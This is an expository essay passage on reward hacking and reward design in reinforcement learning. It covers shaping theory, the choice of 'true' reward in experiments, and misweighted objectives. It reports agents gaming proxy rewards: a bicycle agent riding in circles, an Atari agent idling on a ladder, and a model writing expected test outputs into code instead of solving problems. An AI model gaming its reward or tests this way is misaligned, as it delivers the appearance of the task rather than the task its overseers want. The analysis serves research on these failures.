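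Their poorer patient has a better case when the health loss is small. Most people presumably care about both health and cost, and would judge a policy by something like

health return − λ × treatment cost,

where λ is the number of health points that a dollar is worth. On this objective, the cost-trained policy beats the base policy only if λ times the money saved exceeds 526,400 points, the difference between −72.6 and −599.0 thousand. Neither study chose a λ, because each made one of the two considerations the whole of the true reward.

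### What later experiments do with the chosen reward

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison in five environments. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. The fourth column is for agents trained on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy, using the best form and strength the researchers tried.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
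|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a worse true return than the base policy in every environment. This is good evidence that the penalty works against the failures the experimenters had in mind. It is weak evidence about how common such failures are, because they tuned the training settings partly to ensure reward hacking would occur without the penalty. They also used the true reward to identify the best penalty. With cost as the true reward for glucose, a different penalty might have performed best.

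Even the traffic rewards contain more than commute time and average speed. Liu and colleagues list two other terms in each, acceleration with a weight of 1 and headway (the gap between cars) with a weight of 0.1. The two rewards differ only in the third term, which has a weight of 1 and measures either commute time or speed.

Experimenters also use the chosen true reward to simulate human preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that repairs a faulty proxy by asking which of two runs people prefer. They sampled the answers from the true reward, which is standard practice because expert judgements are expensive, and the glucose task alone used 1,521 comparisons per round. They took health risk as the true reward, so their simulated people favour healthier runs, and the method learns to correct a reward that measures only cost. If they had assigned the roles as Pan and colleagues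 did, the simulated people would have favoured cheaper treatment, and the same method would have "repaired" a reward for health. The experiment therefore tests how well the method recovers whatever preference the researchers supply.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid relying on a single true reward. They assume only that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy over the base policy's behavior, and they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits that assumption. In one version, the candidate rewards are all weighted sums of a known list of features. They then test the agents on many sets of weights drawn at random between 0 and 1. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about weights, but someone still has to choose r and supply the features, and political cost can't receive any weight if it isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues used values of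 r from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

### Asking a panel of experts

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had a panel of three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners choose the true objectives for 15 environments. The experts separately proposed objectives for each environment. Over three rounds, they rated the proposals from 1 to 5 for relevance and gave written reasons. An objective passed if at least four of the five experts (80%) rated it 4 or higher and a statistic for agreement beyond chance was above 0.7. For simulated business applications, the experts also played users, developers and business stakeholders to reveal conflicts.

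Having a panel of five experts agree on the objective is more careful than having one team write down its own preference, and it gives other researchers a procedure to criticise. But their agreement doesn't make the objective the right one. For the Atari games, the panel chose measures of completing the game. For four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to run or hop, it chose energy efficiency.

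Energy efficiency is an odd choice of true objective for MuJoCo. The standard rewards for these tasks are mainly for moving forward, with a small control penalty that grows with the force the agent applies. If the agents trained on those rewards, energy was a minor term in the proxy but the whole of the true objective. An agent that ran fast and wasted energy could be behaving as the standard reward encourages, since its designers made the energy penalty small, and still look like a reward hacker. If the efficiency measure ignores distance, an agent would do best by lying still.

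Shihab and colleagues collected 15,247 training episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of them as hacking or not, with high agreement, and found hacking in 21.3%. Having experts label the other 13,091 would have cost too much, so the team ran six automatic detectors and counted an episode as hacking if at least three flagged it. The team acknowledges that this is circular, because the same detectors both label the episodes and find the patterns in them. They therefore report the detectors' accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes and treat the larger set as exploratory. Results from the larger set also depend on the three-detector rule. Only one or two detectors flagged a further 18.3% of its episodes, and the team thinks many of these were subtle or emerging cases of hacking.

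Restricting the accuracy figures to expert labels fixes one kind of circularity, but the results still depend on the panel's choice of true reward. One detector tracks the ratio of the proxy reward to the true reward, and another tracks the correlation between them. If the panel had chosen distance covered instead of energy efficiency, both detectors could have flagged different episodes than they did.

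In one of the paper's simulated applications, a robot gained 78% in speed and lost 43% in precision. That trade-off is a failure for a surgical robot but might be acceptable for one that sorts laundry. Shihab and colleagues list contested objectives among the limits of their method, which requires a well-defined true objective.

### A performance function that the agent never sees

Leike and colleagues score the AI Safety Gridworlds with a hidden performance function. In one of them, a robot waters tomatoes, and when it stands at the sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it whether or not they are. Laidlaw and colleagues reused this environment with a true reward that depends on how many tomatoes the robot has really watered, and a proxy that also rewards standing at the sprinkler. Agents trained on the proxy scored 2.35 on the true reward, compared with 5.86 for the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell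 and colleagues later rearranged the tomatoes to make the task harder.

The tomato proxy has the same form as the delivery robot's mixed reward, a task reward plus a bonus for being in a particular place. Nobody asks whether the designer wanted the robot at the sprinkler, because in the story, the bonus comes from a mistaken perception. The delivery robot's checkpoint bonus has no such explanation, so it could be a training aid or part of the company's goal. A hidden performance function is convincing when the background story rules out other readings of the reward, as it does for the tomato proxy.

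Language-model researchers can define a clear true reward by using questions with known answers. In one test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, some of which come with a hint. The proxy reward goes to the hinted answer when there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise, while the true reward always goes to the correct answer. The researchers can compute both rewards from an answer key, but they decided that only correctness mattered. A user who wanted the model to follow hints would score the same answers differently.

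### A larger model as the true reward

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers often score the answers with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. To study hacking, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a larger reward model, often called the gold reward model, as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did the same, using a model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. As the table above shows, training on the small model's scores lowered the large model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. Liu and colleagues used the same pair of models.

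A gold reward model can easily score any answer, and a larger model is plausibly harder to exploit. But it is a mixture that nobody has written down. People who compare two answers may weigh accuracy, tone and length all at once, and the model learns to reproduce their overall choices. A reader who disagrees with the political term in the pandemic simulator can delete it and recalculate the results, but no one can do that with a preference for, say, longer answers inside an 8-billion-parameter network.

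The larger model is still a proxy for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a chatbot on it for comparison because they found that an agent could hack it too with enough optimisation.

As a further check, they used a third model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's. Five training runs used KL regularisation, the usual penalty on changes to a model's word probabilities. Their median gold-model score was 16.81, with a standard deviation of only 0.27, so none of the five can have scored far below the base policy's 16.37. Yet GPT-4o-mini rated one of these runs' answers above the base policy's only 12% of the time, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that run as reward hacking. They based that description on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, although the gold model was supposed to be the true reward.

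## Is a bonus or penalty part of the goal, or only a means to it?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that has only just learned to balance is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that led away.

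This case is easy to call hacking because progress mattered only if the bicycle arrived. The bonus rewarded a means to the goal, so it does not belong in the reference objective. A penalty for jerky steering might be different, since a designer may want a smooth ride whether or not it helps the bicycle arrive.

Researchers who study shaping usually distinguish the original objective from the reward used in training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in classical shaping the original objective remains the standard for evaluation. Devidze (2024), in the thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses separate symbols for the original and designed rewards, trains agents on the designed reward, and scores them on the original. Devidze requires a designed reward to have "invariance", meaning that any policy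 optimal under it is also optimal under the original reward, and warns of reward hacking where this fails.

Under this convention, calling a term "shaping" excludes it from the reference objective. The convention doesn't help when nobody has said which terms are shaping, as with the delivery robot's checkpoint bonus.

### A bonus that cancels out

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. Moving right and then back then earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 instead of −2. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

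The remedy is to charge 3 for each move to the left. A round trip then costs 2 again, and moving right still looks attractive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy into potential shaping, which appeared earlier among the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies. It adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s.

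To see why it is safe, take a loop through three states with γ = 1. The added rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the agent can't profit from going round. The same cancellation works over a whole episode of H steps with discounting. The reward at step t counts γᵗ times, so the added terms sum to

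Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the last state's term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every episode from a given start, so it can't change the ranking of policies.

The shaping reward for a single step can still look like a loophole. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is −10 at a place ten moves from the goal. An agent that stays there receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, apparently for doing nothing. Over an endless episode, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting. But an agent that goes straight to the goal, where the potential is zero, also receives a discounted total of 10 from shaping, so standing still gives no advantage.

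Klassen's slides also give the standard proof that the optimal policy survives. Let Q\*(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward and the best return after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

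Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. Sometimes such an assumption is reasonable. If the delivery robot earned 0.3 for every move towards the customer and lost nothing extra for retreating, stepping back and forth would still lose it 0.1, because the energy penalty for two moves is 0.4. This bonus isn't potential-based, but the energy penalty keeps it from causing the bicycle's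 problem.

### The final state

The cancellation requires the last potential, Φ(s_H), to be zero. Each step of shaping subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, but when an episode ends, no next step subtracts the last one. Researchers often end episodes after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final state then depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return.

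In the delivery robot example, the potential's value at the end of an episode can change which policy is better. Suppose the designer replaces the checkpoint bonus with a potential of 9 at the checkpoint and zero everywhere else. A robot that moves to the checkpoint and waits there until time runs out keeps the 9 and loses 0.2 for energy, for a total of 8.8. Policy A, which delivers directly, gains 9 on entering the checkpoint and loses it on leaving, so it ends with 10 − 2 = 8. Waiting is now the better policy. If the designer instead sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out, the waiting robot loses its 9 at the last step and ends with −0.2.

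Under that condition, giving the checkpoint a potential of 2 makes the original bonus harmless, because the robot gains 2 each time it enters and loses 2 each time it leaves.

| Policy | Bonus of 2 per entry | Potential of 2 at the checkpoint | Task reward minus energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivers in 10 moves | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B: circles the checkpoint | 16 | −4 | −4 |
| C: stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
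| D: shuttles, then delivers | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns are identical. The shaped reward and the reward without the checkpoint rank all the policies the same way, so whether the checkpoint belongs in the reference objective no longer affects the ranking.

This also suggests that we can find out what a term is for by asking the designer whether they would mind if it cancelled out. Suppose the company wrote its energy penalty as a potential equal to the charge left in the battery. The robot would lose 0.2 for each move, but at the end of the episode it would also lose reward equal to the remaining charge, so the total penalty would be the same for every policy. A company that wanted to limit energy use would object, but one that included the penalty only to stop the robot from dawdling during training might not. Likewise, a company that regards the checkpoint as a security post would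 not accept the potential in the table, because it makes visits worthless.

Rewriting a bonus this way can make it less useful. If the potential rises at the checkpoint and falls again soon afterwards, it gives the robot little help with the rest of the route. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the best return still available from each state, so it rises all the way to the goal. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and subgoals substantially reduced learning time. But in a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal benefits in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the weight designers gave them.

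Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives perhaps the clearest reason to leave such terms out of the reference objective. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, starting from an arbitrary number. Wiewiora proved that a learner whose estimates start from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. The bonus is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about which states are promising, and it would make little sense to judge the agent against that guess.

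### Giving an agent a different reward on purpose

Preserving the optimal policy matters less if the agent will never find it. Real agents have limited training time and memory, and some can plan only a few moves ahead. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this into a problem of its own in 2009, now known as the optimal reward problem. The designer has an objective F and a particular agent, and looks for the reward

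r\* = the r that maximises E[F(what this agent does when it learns from r)].

This formula allows r\* to differ from F. In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis attributed the benefit of a different reward to the agent's limits. A limited agent may do better on F when it learns from a different reward, while an agent without limits could do no better than learn from F itself.

Suppose F is the delivery robot's task reward minus its energy cost, and the robot plans only three moves ahead. The customer is ten moves away, so the robot's plans include the energy cost of moving but never the delivery. It stands still and scores 0 on F. Now suppose we add 0.3 for each move towards the customer and subtract 0.3 for each move away. Each step forward now earns 0.1 after the energy cost of 0.2, so the robot sets off and eventually delivers, scoring 8 on F. If the bonus were only 0.1, the robot would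 stay where it was. An ideal planner would deliver under either bonus, so even when a bonus doesn't change what an ideal planner does, its size can change what a limited one does.

Animals may similarly have evolved built-in desires for food and play because these desires speed up learning, even though they are only indirectly related to genetic fitness. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) mentions this idea.

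In the optimal reward problem, F is defined as the reference objective. A limited agent that collects little of its own reward but does well on F has given the designer what they wanted, while an agent that collects a lot of reward but does poorly on F is hacking. But the designer chose r\* for a particular agent, and it may not suit a more capable one. A stronger planner could find reward-collecting loops that the weaker one never found, so designers need to check the reward again when they change the agent.

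*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates the person who has a goal from the agent that learns. It examines the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In its "objective goals" case, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe things that the agent doesn't. For instance, a delivery company might hear from a customer that a parcel arrived crushed, which its robot has no sensor to detect. The paper proves that a reward can reproduce the designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are standard conditions of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how much a preference between two futures weakens when the same event precedes both.

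Their reward must meet a stricter requirement than r\*. It has to rank policies as the designer does, whereas r\* only has to make one particular agent behave well. Their reward is also unique up to a positive scale factor, because it represents preferences over every possible finite history, including unfinished ones. Adding even a potential-based bonus would therefore misrepresent the designer's preferences between some histories, although the same bonus is safe to train on. So a reward that describes what someone wants may need different values from one used to train an agent.

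### A small reward in the wrong place

If a bonus for a means is small, one might expect it to do little harm. Marklund and colleagues constructed a simple example in which it leads to the worst possible outcome. There are three states:

- a common state, with reward 0;
- an instrumental goal, with reward −1;
- a terminal goal, with a large reward M.

In each state the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent usually spends a long time there. A move from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, from which the agent always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1.

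Now suppose the training reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 (a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal) instead of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps moving averages about 1.03 on this proxy, because it spends 98% of its time in the common state. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 5. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying at the instrumental goal, even though the true average there is −1, compared with 0 for remaining in the common state and 0.97 for the best policy.

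A large M doesn't help the agent here. A condition that Marklund and colleagues derive implies that staying scores higher under the M/20 proxy whenever ε is below 1/19. With the numbers above, even a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal would be enough to make staying score higher.

Their Theorem 1 covers a whole family of proxies. The relative value V\*(s) measures how much future reward the agent can expect from state s under the best policy, compared with the long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β, with β above 0 and at most 1, if

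c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some constants c > 0 and k. Rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average, so the essential part is the mixture on the right, a little of what the designer wants replaced by a little of what leads to it. According to the theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is optimal for r̂ has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

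The proof gives ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² as sufficient conditions. For β = 0.1, these thresholds are about 0.033 and 900. They aren't necessary, because the agent already fails with the M/20 proxy at M = 100, where β is about 0.06 and the proof's threshold for M is roughly 2,400.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example and to policies that are optimal for the proxy, which training may not find. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive to hold exactly in realistic settings, and they leave a more general result to future work. They expect similar failures where the agent can't often revisit states with high reward but can often revisit states that are valuable only for what they lead to. Many tasks plausibly fit this description, since finishing usually ends the opportunity to earn more, but the evidence they give consists of examples.

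The best example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent using a reward model learned from people's judgements. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The reward model rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

Nobody had deliberately added a bonus for the ladder. Marklund and colleagues explain how such a bonus can enter a reward learned from human choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends closer to success, even if neither contains any success. A standard method treats this preference as evidence of immediate reward. If the clips are single moves from the same state, and people's choices follow a model that takes future reward into account, the method recovers V\* up to a constant. A learned reward can therefore contain means as well as ends without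 listing them separately, which makes a reward model a doubtful choice of reference objective.

Klassen recommends V\* as the ideal potential for potential-based shaping, yet using V\* as the reward is disastrous in Marklund and colleagues' example. Shaping rewards the change in V\*, so the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. A proxy that conflates reward and value rewards the level of V\*, so the agent collects reward again for every step it spends in a promising state.

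### Bonuses for exploring

An exploration bonus is usually clearly a means. A designer who rewards novelty in a maze wants the agent to find the exit, not to explore forever. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed in 2018 how such a bonus can go wrong. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it failed to predict what it would see next, which normally encourages it to visit unfamiliar places. They put a television in its maze and gave it an action that changed the channel at random. The pictures never became predictable, so the agent could keep earning the bonus by changing the channel, and the television greatly slowed its learning.

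Watching the television teaches the agent little about the maze, so the bonus fails as a measure of useful exploration. But even a perfect measure of exploration would be the wrong standard for judging the agent, because an agent could keep discovering new rooms and still fail at the task by ignoring the exit.

The full training reward is hard to use as the reference, partly because it changes during training. A bonus for novelty falls as the agent visits a place more often, so the same behaviour earns less later in training. Designers may also phase a bonus out deliberately. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. Judging the final agent by the full reward would then mean choosing which stage's reward to use, and the obvious choice is the last stage's, which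 is the task reward alone.

Another approach is to convert exploration bonuses into potential-based ones. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for potentials that depend on more than the current state, such as the agent's history. Because the agent can affect where it ends up, the final state is again a problem, and the solution is the same: set the last potential to zero.

Chen and colleagues (2022) instead kept the task reward as an explicit constraint. Their agent maximises the task reward plus the exploration bonus, but only among policies whose task return is as high as it could be without the bonus. Training adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically, reducing it when exploration hurts task performance. The bonus can then affect which of several equally good policies is chosen, but it can't make up for doing the task badly.

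A constraint of this kind may not correspond to any fixed reward. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one reward while keeping another above some level, and show that such goals can violate the axioms of rational choice. In their example, a person prefers one option to another but reverses that preference when each is mixed with the same third option. So a designer who wants an agent to explore only when this doesn't hurt task performance may need a reference objective that isn't a weighted sum.

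### Paying the bonus only for success

A simpler safeguard is to give a bonus only when the agent succeeds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, using language models that solve mathematics problems. A model writes eight answers to each problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct one. An answer can also receive a bonus for differing from the other seven, either in its wording or in the formulas it uses.

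Hu and colleagues first present their bonus as potential-based, with the diversity of the text so far as the potential, and conclude that it can't change which policies are optimal. This appears to be a mistake. By their own calculation, the added terms for a complete answer sum to γᵀd, where d is the diversity of the finished answer and T is its length. That is the final potential, which the theorem requires to be zero. If they had set it to zero, the added terms would have summed to zero and had no influence on which answer was best.

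They also recognised that a model might exploit the bonus during training, because different answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and their experiments confirmed this. When they gave the diversity bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers became extremely long and test performance fell severely. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. A version that combined both measures of diversity averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a similar method without the bonus.

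The condition ensures that a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, but the mixed reward can still favor a less accurate model. Suppose the bonus is worth up to 0.3. A model that is right 90% of the time, with highly varied answers, can average 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, while a model that is always right but doesn't vary its answers averages 1. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by capping the bonus and gradually lowering its weight.

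For the delivery robot, giving the checkpoint bonus only if the parcel arrives would rule out policy B by lowering its score from 16 to −4. But policy D, which shuttles at the checkpoint before it delivers, would still score 18, more than A's 10. Chen and colleagues' constraint would also allow D if the task reward covered only deliveries, but would exclude it if the task reward also covered energy. Both methods protect whatever the designer includes in the definition of success, so neither can be used to decide what to include.

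### Is reward an objective at all?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that it is a mistake to think of reward as the trained agent's objective. In common training methods, a high reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it, and a low reward weakens the ones that led to it. Reward is therefore a tool for shaping the agent. On Turner's view, the agent need not want reward, and reward doesn't automatically express how good an outcome is.

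Turner argues that people who cite the many known cases of reward hacking as evidence against this view confuse finding an unintended way to score well with valuing the score for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test results into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well. That doesn't show that it values the score itself, as a model might if it overwrote the stored reward. Turner also predicted that training would not produce agents that mainly pursue reward itself, but has since become less confident, because language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The more basic point, that being a training signal doesn't make something a goal, doesn't depend on this prediction.

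If Turner is right about that, there is no special reason to use the full mixed reward as the reference objective. Maximising the training reward would not excuse policy B, nor would leaving some of it uncollected count against policy A. This view fits the bicycle example, the optimal reward problem and exploration bonuses well, since in each the designer rewards something that nobody wants for its own sake.

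One reply is that designers sometimes use a reward to state what they want. Bowling and colleagues' result implies that this is coherent when the designer's preferences satisfy their axioms. A company may subtract 0.2 per move because that is what the energy costs, and may also use the penalty to train the robot to take fewer moves. The penalty is then both a means and part of the goal, so it would be wrong to drop it from the reference objective merely because it appeared in a training reward.

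Another reply is that training favours behaviour that earns reward, whatever the agent wants. The agent on the bicycle didn't need to care about its bonus to end up riding in circles. Turner can accept this, because it concerns what a reward is likely to produce, not what it means. But even someone who would never judge an agent by the full mixed reward has reason to study it, since the policies that earn the most of it indicate where training may lead.

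## If the weights are wrong, is the agent hacking or obeying?

Suppose the company raises the delivery robot's energy cost from 0.2 to 1.5 per move. On the full mixed reward, policy A, which delivers in ten moves, now earns 10 + 2 − 15 = −3. Policy B, which circles the checkpoint, earns 20 − 30 = −10, and policy C, which stands still, earns 0. (The robot could do slightly better than C by stepping onto the checkpoint and stopping there, which earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.)

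Removing the checkpoint bonus doesn't help. A then earns −5 and C still earns 0, so if no route to the customer is shorter than A's, no behavior scores higher than standing still. The company values both remaining terms for their own sake, since it wants parcels to arrive and would rather not waste energy. Yet the robot can follow the stated objective perfectly by standing still and delivering no parcels.

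A delivery pays 10 and takes ten moves, so the trip is worth making only if a move costs less than 1. If energy really costs the company 1.5 per move, the robot is right to stay put. But suppose 1.5 was a typo and a move really costs 0.2. The reference objective then has the same terms as the training reward but different weights, and A scores 8 on it while C scores 0. Changing from A to C raises the training return and lowers the reference return, so the two rewards are hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. If A is the base policy, C is also reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

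These definitions treat a wrong weight like any other error in the reward. Many people would hesitate to do the same, because the robot found no loophole and only followed the weights it was given. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) dislike the term "reward hacking" even for blatant cases, because they think it unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. But we can use the term to describe a gap between two objectives without blaming anyone, so their objection doesn't settle whether a wrong weight can create such a gap.

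### On the Pareto frontier or below it

One way to separate the cases is to compare policies term by term, without any weights. In the standard definition, which *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives, a policy π Pareto-dominates a policy π′ if

J⁽ᵐ⁾(π) ≥ J⁽ᵐ⁾(π′) for every objective m,

with a strict inequality for at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the results of all such policies form the Pareto frontier. The table applies this to the robot, including policy D, which shuttles at the checkpoint and then delivers.

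| Policy | Parcels | Moves | Checkpoint entries | Dominated by, if parcels and energy count | Dominated by, if checkpoint visits count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 | none | none |
| B | 0 | 20 | 10 | A, C and D | none |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| D | 1 | 20 | 6 | A | none |

If only parcels and energy count, B and D are wasteful whatever weight the company gives energy. C is on the frontier because none of the others uses as little energy. The company can reach these verdicts without knowing its weights, but it must first decide whether it wants checkpoint visits.

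A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is always on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. So if the training reward contains exactly the wanted terms, measured correctly, a wrong weight can only move the best policy to a different point on the frontier. Wrong weights alone therefore can't explain a dominated policy. The reward may include something unwanted, such as the checkpoint bonus in D's case, or omit something wanted, or training may have stopped before reaching the best policy.

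This is a good reason to reserve "hacking" for dominated policies. Nobody who cares only about parcels and energy could prefer D to A, so calling D a hack doesn't depend on a disputed number. The distinction also helps the company choose a repair, since it can fix C by changing a weight, but to fix D it has to decide what to do about the checkpoint bonus.

But the frontier test accepts a lot of bad behaviour. It passes a robot that never delivers and fails one that wastes a single move in a thousand deliveries. Adding terms weakens the test further, as the last column shows. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) says that Pareto optimality among the terms is "not sufficient" when the standard is a true reward that is unknown during training.

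A company can often reject C without knowing the exact weights. If it is sure that the penalty per move should be between 0.1 and 0.9, it needs only to know that A scores higher than C throughout that range. Checking the whole plausible range seems a better test for misweighting than dominance alone, because it also catches policies that are efficient at something nobody would want under any plausible weights. It also excuses small errors in the weights, which often do no harm. Only one of Pan and colleagues' four misweighted proxies led to a fall in the true reward.

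### Weights that nobody chose deliberately

Knox and colleagues applied a test of this kind to published rewards for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 publications, studied ten in detail, and could make the calculation for nine. For each reward, they compared a car that arrives safely, one that crashes halfway, and one that stays parked.

Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. For a finer comparison, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

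G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes).

At this break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. Since the crash comes halfway through a trip, the distance per collision is

[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length.

For example, suppose arriving earns 10, crashing earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Then p is 0.9, or nine safe trips per crash. On a 10 km route, the break-even rate is one collision every 95 km, and any car that crashes less often scores better driving than parked.

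Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager could score better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. For the others, the gap is too large to depend on exactly how much risk society accepts.

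These weights are unlikely to reflect anyone's considered judgment of how bad crashes are. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. A small crash penalty can help the agent learn. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked, much as the delivery robot does at 1.5 per move.

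The designers therefore want the crash penalty for its own sake, but its size is partly a training aid, like the shaping terms in the previous section. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping a separate true reward with an acceptable risk tolerance. The training penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the car improves.

A car that crashes every 100 km may be obeying its reward, and may even be on the frontier between progress and safety. The reward still isn't a sensible standard for judging the car, because nobody decided that a crash matters as little as the reward implies.

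Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every term in money, so that the weights come from outside the training process. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Things like passengers' comfort are harder to price, but people can at least debate a proposed price.

### The written weight and the effective weight

Language-model developers face the same problem when they add several rewards together. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such sums need manually tuned weights. Recent experiments also show that the written weights can be a poor predictor of the trade-off that training produces.

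One reason is how the common training method GRPO works. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer by how many standard deviations its total reward is above or below the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewards that vary more have more influence on this score. When the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the score is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the total's. Two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1 therefore have correlations of 0.98 and 0.20, so the second has much less effect on training even though the designer gave both the same weight.

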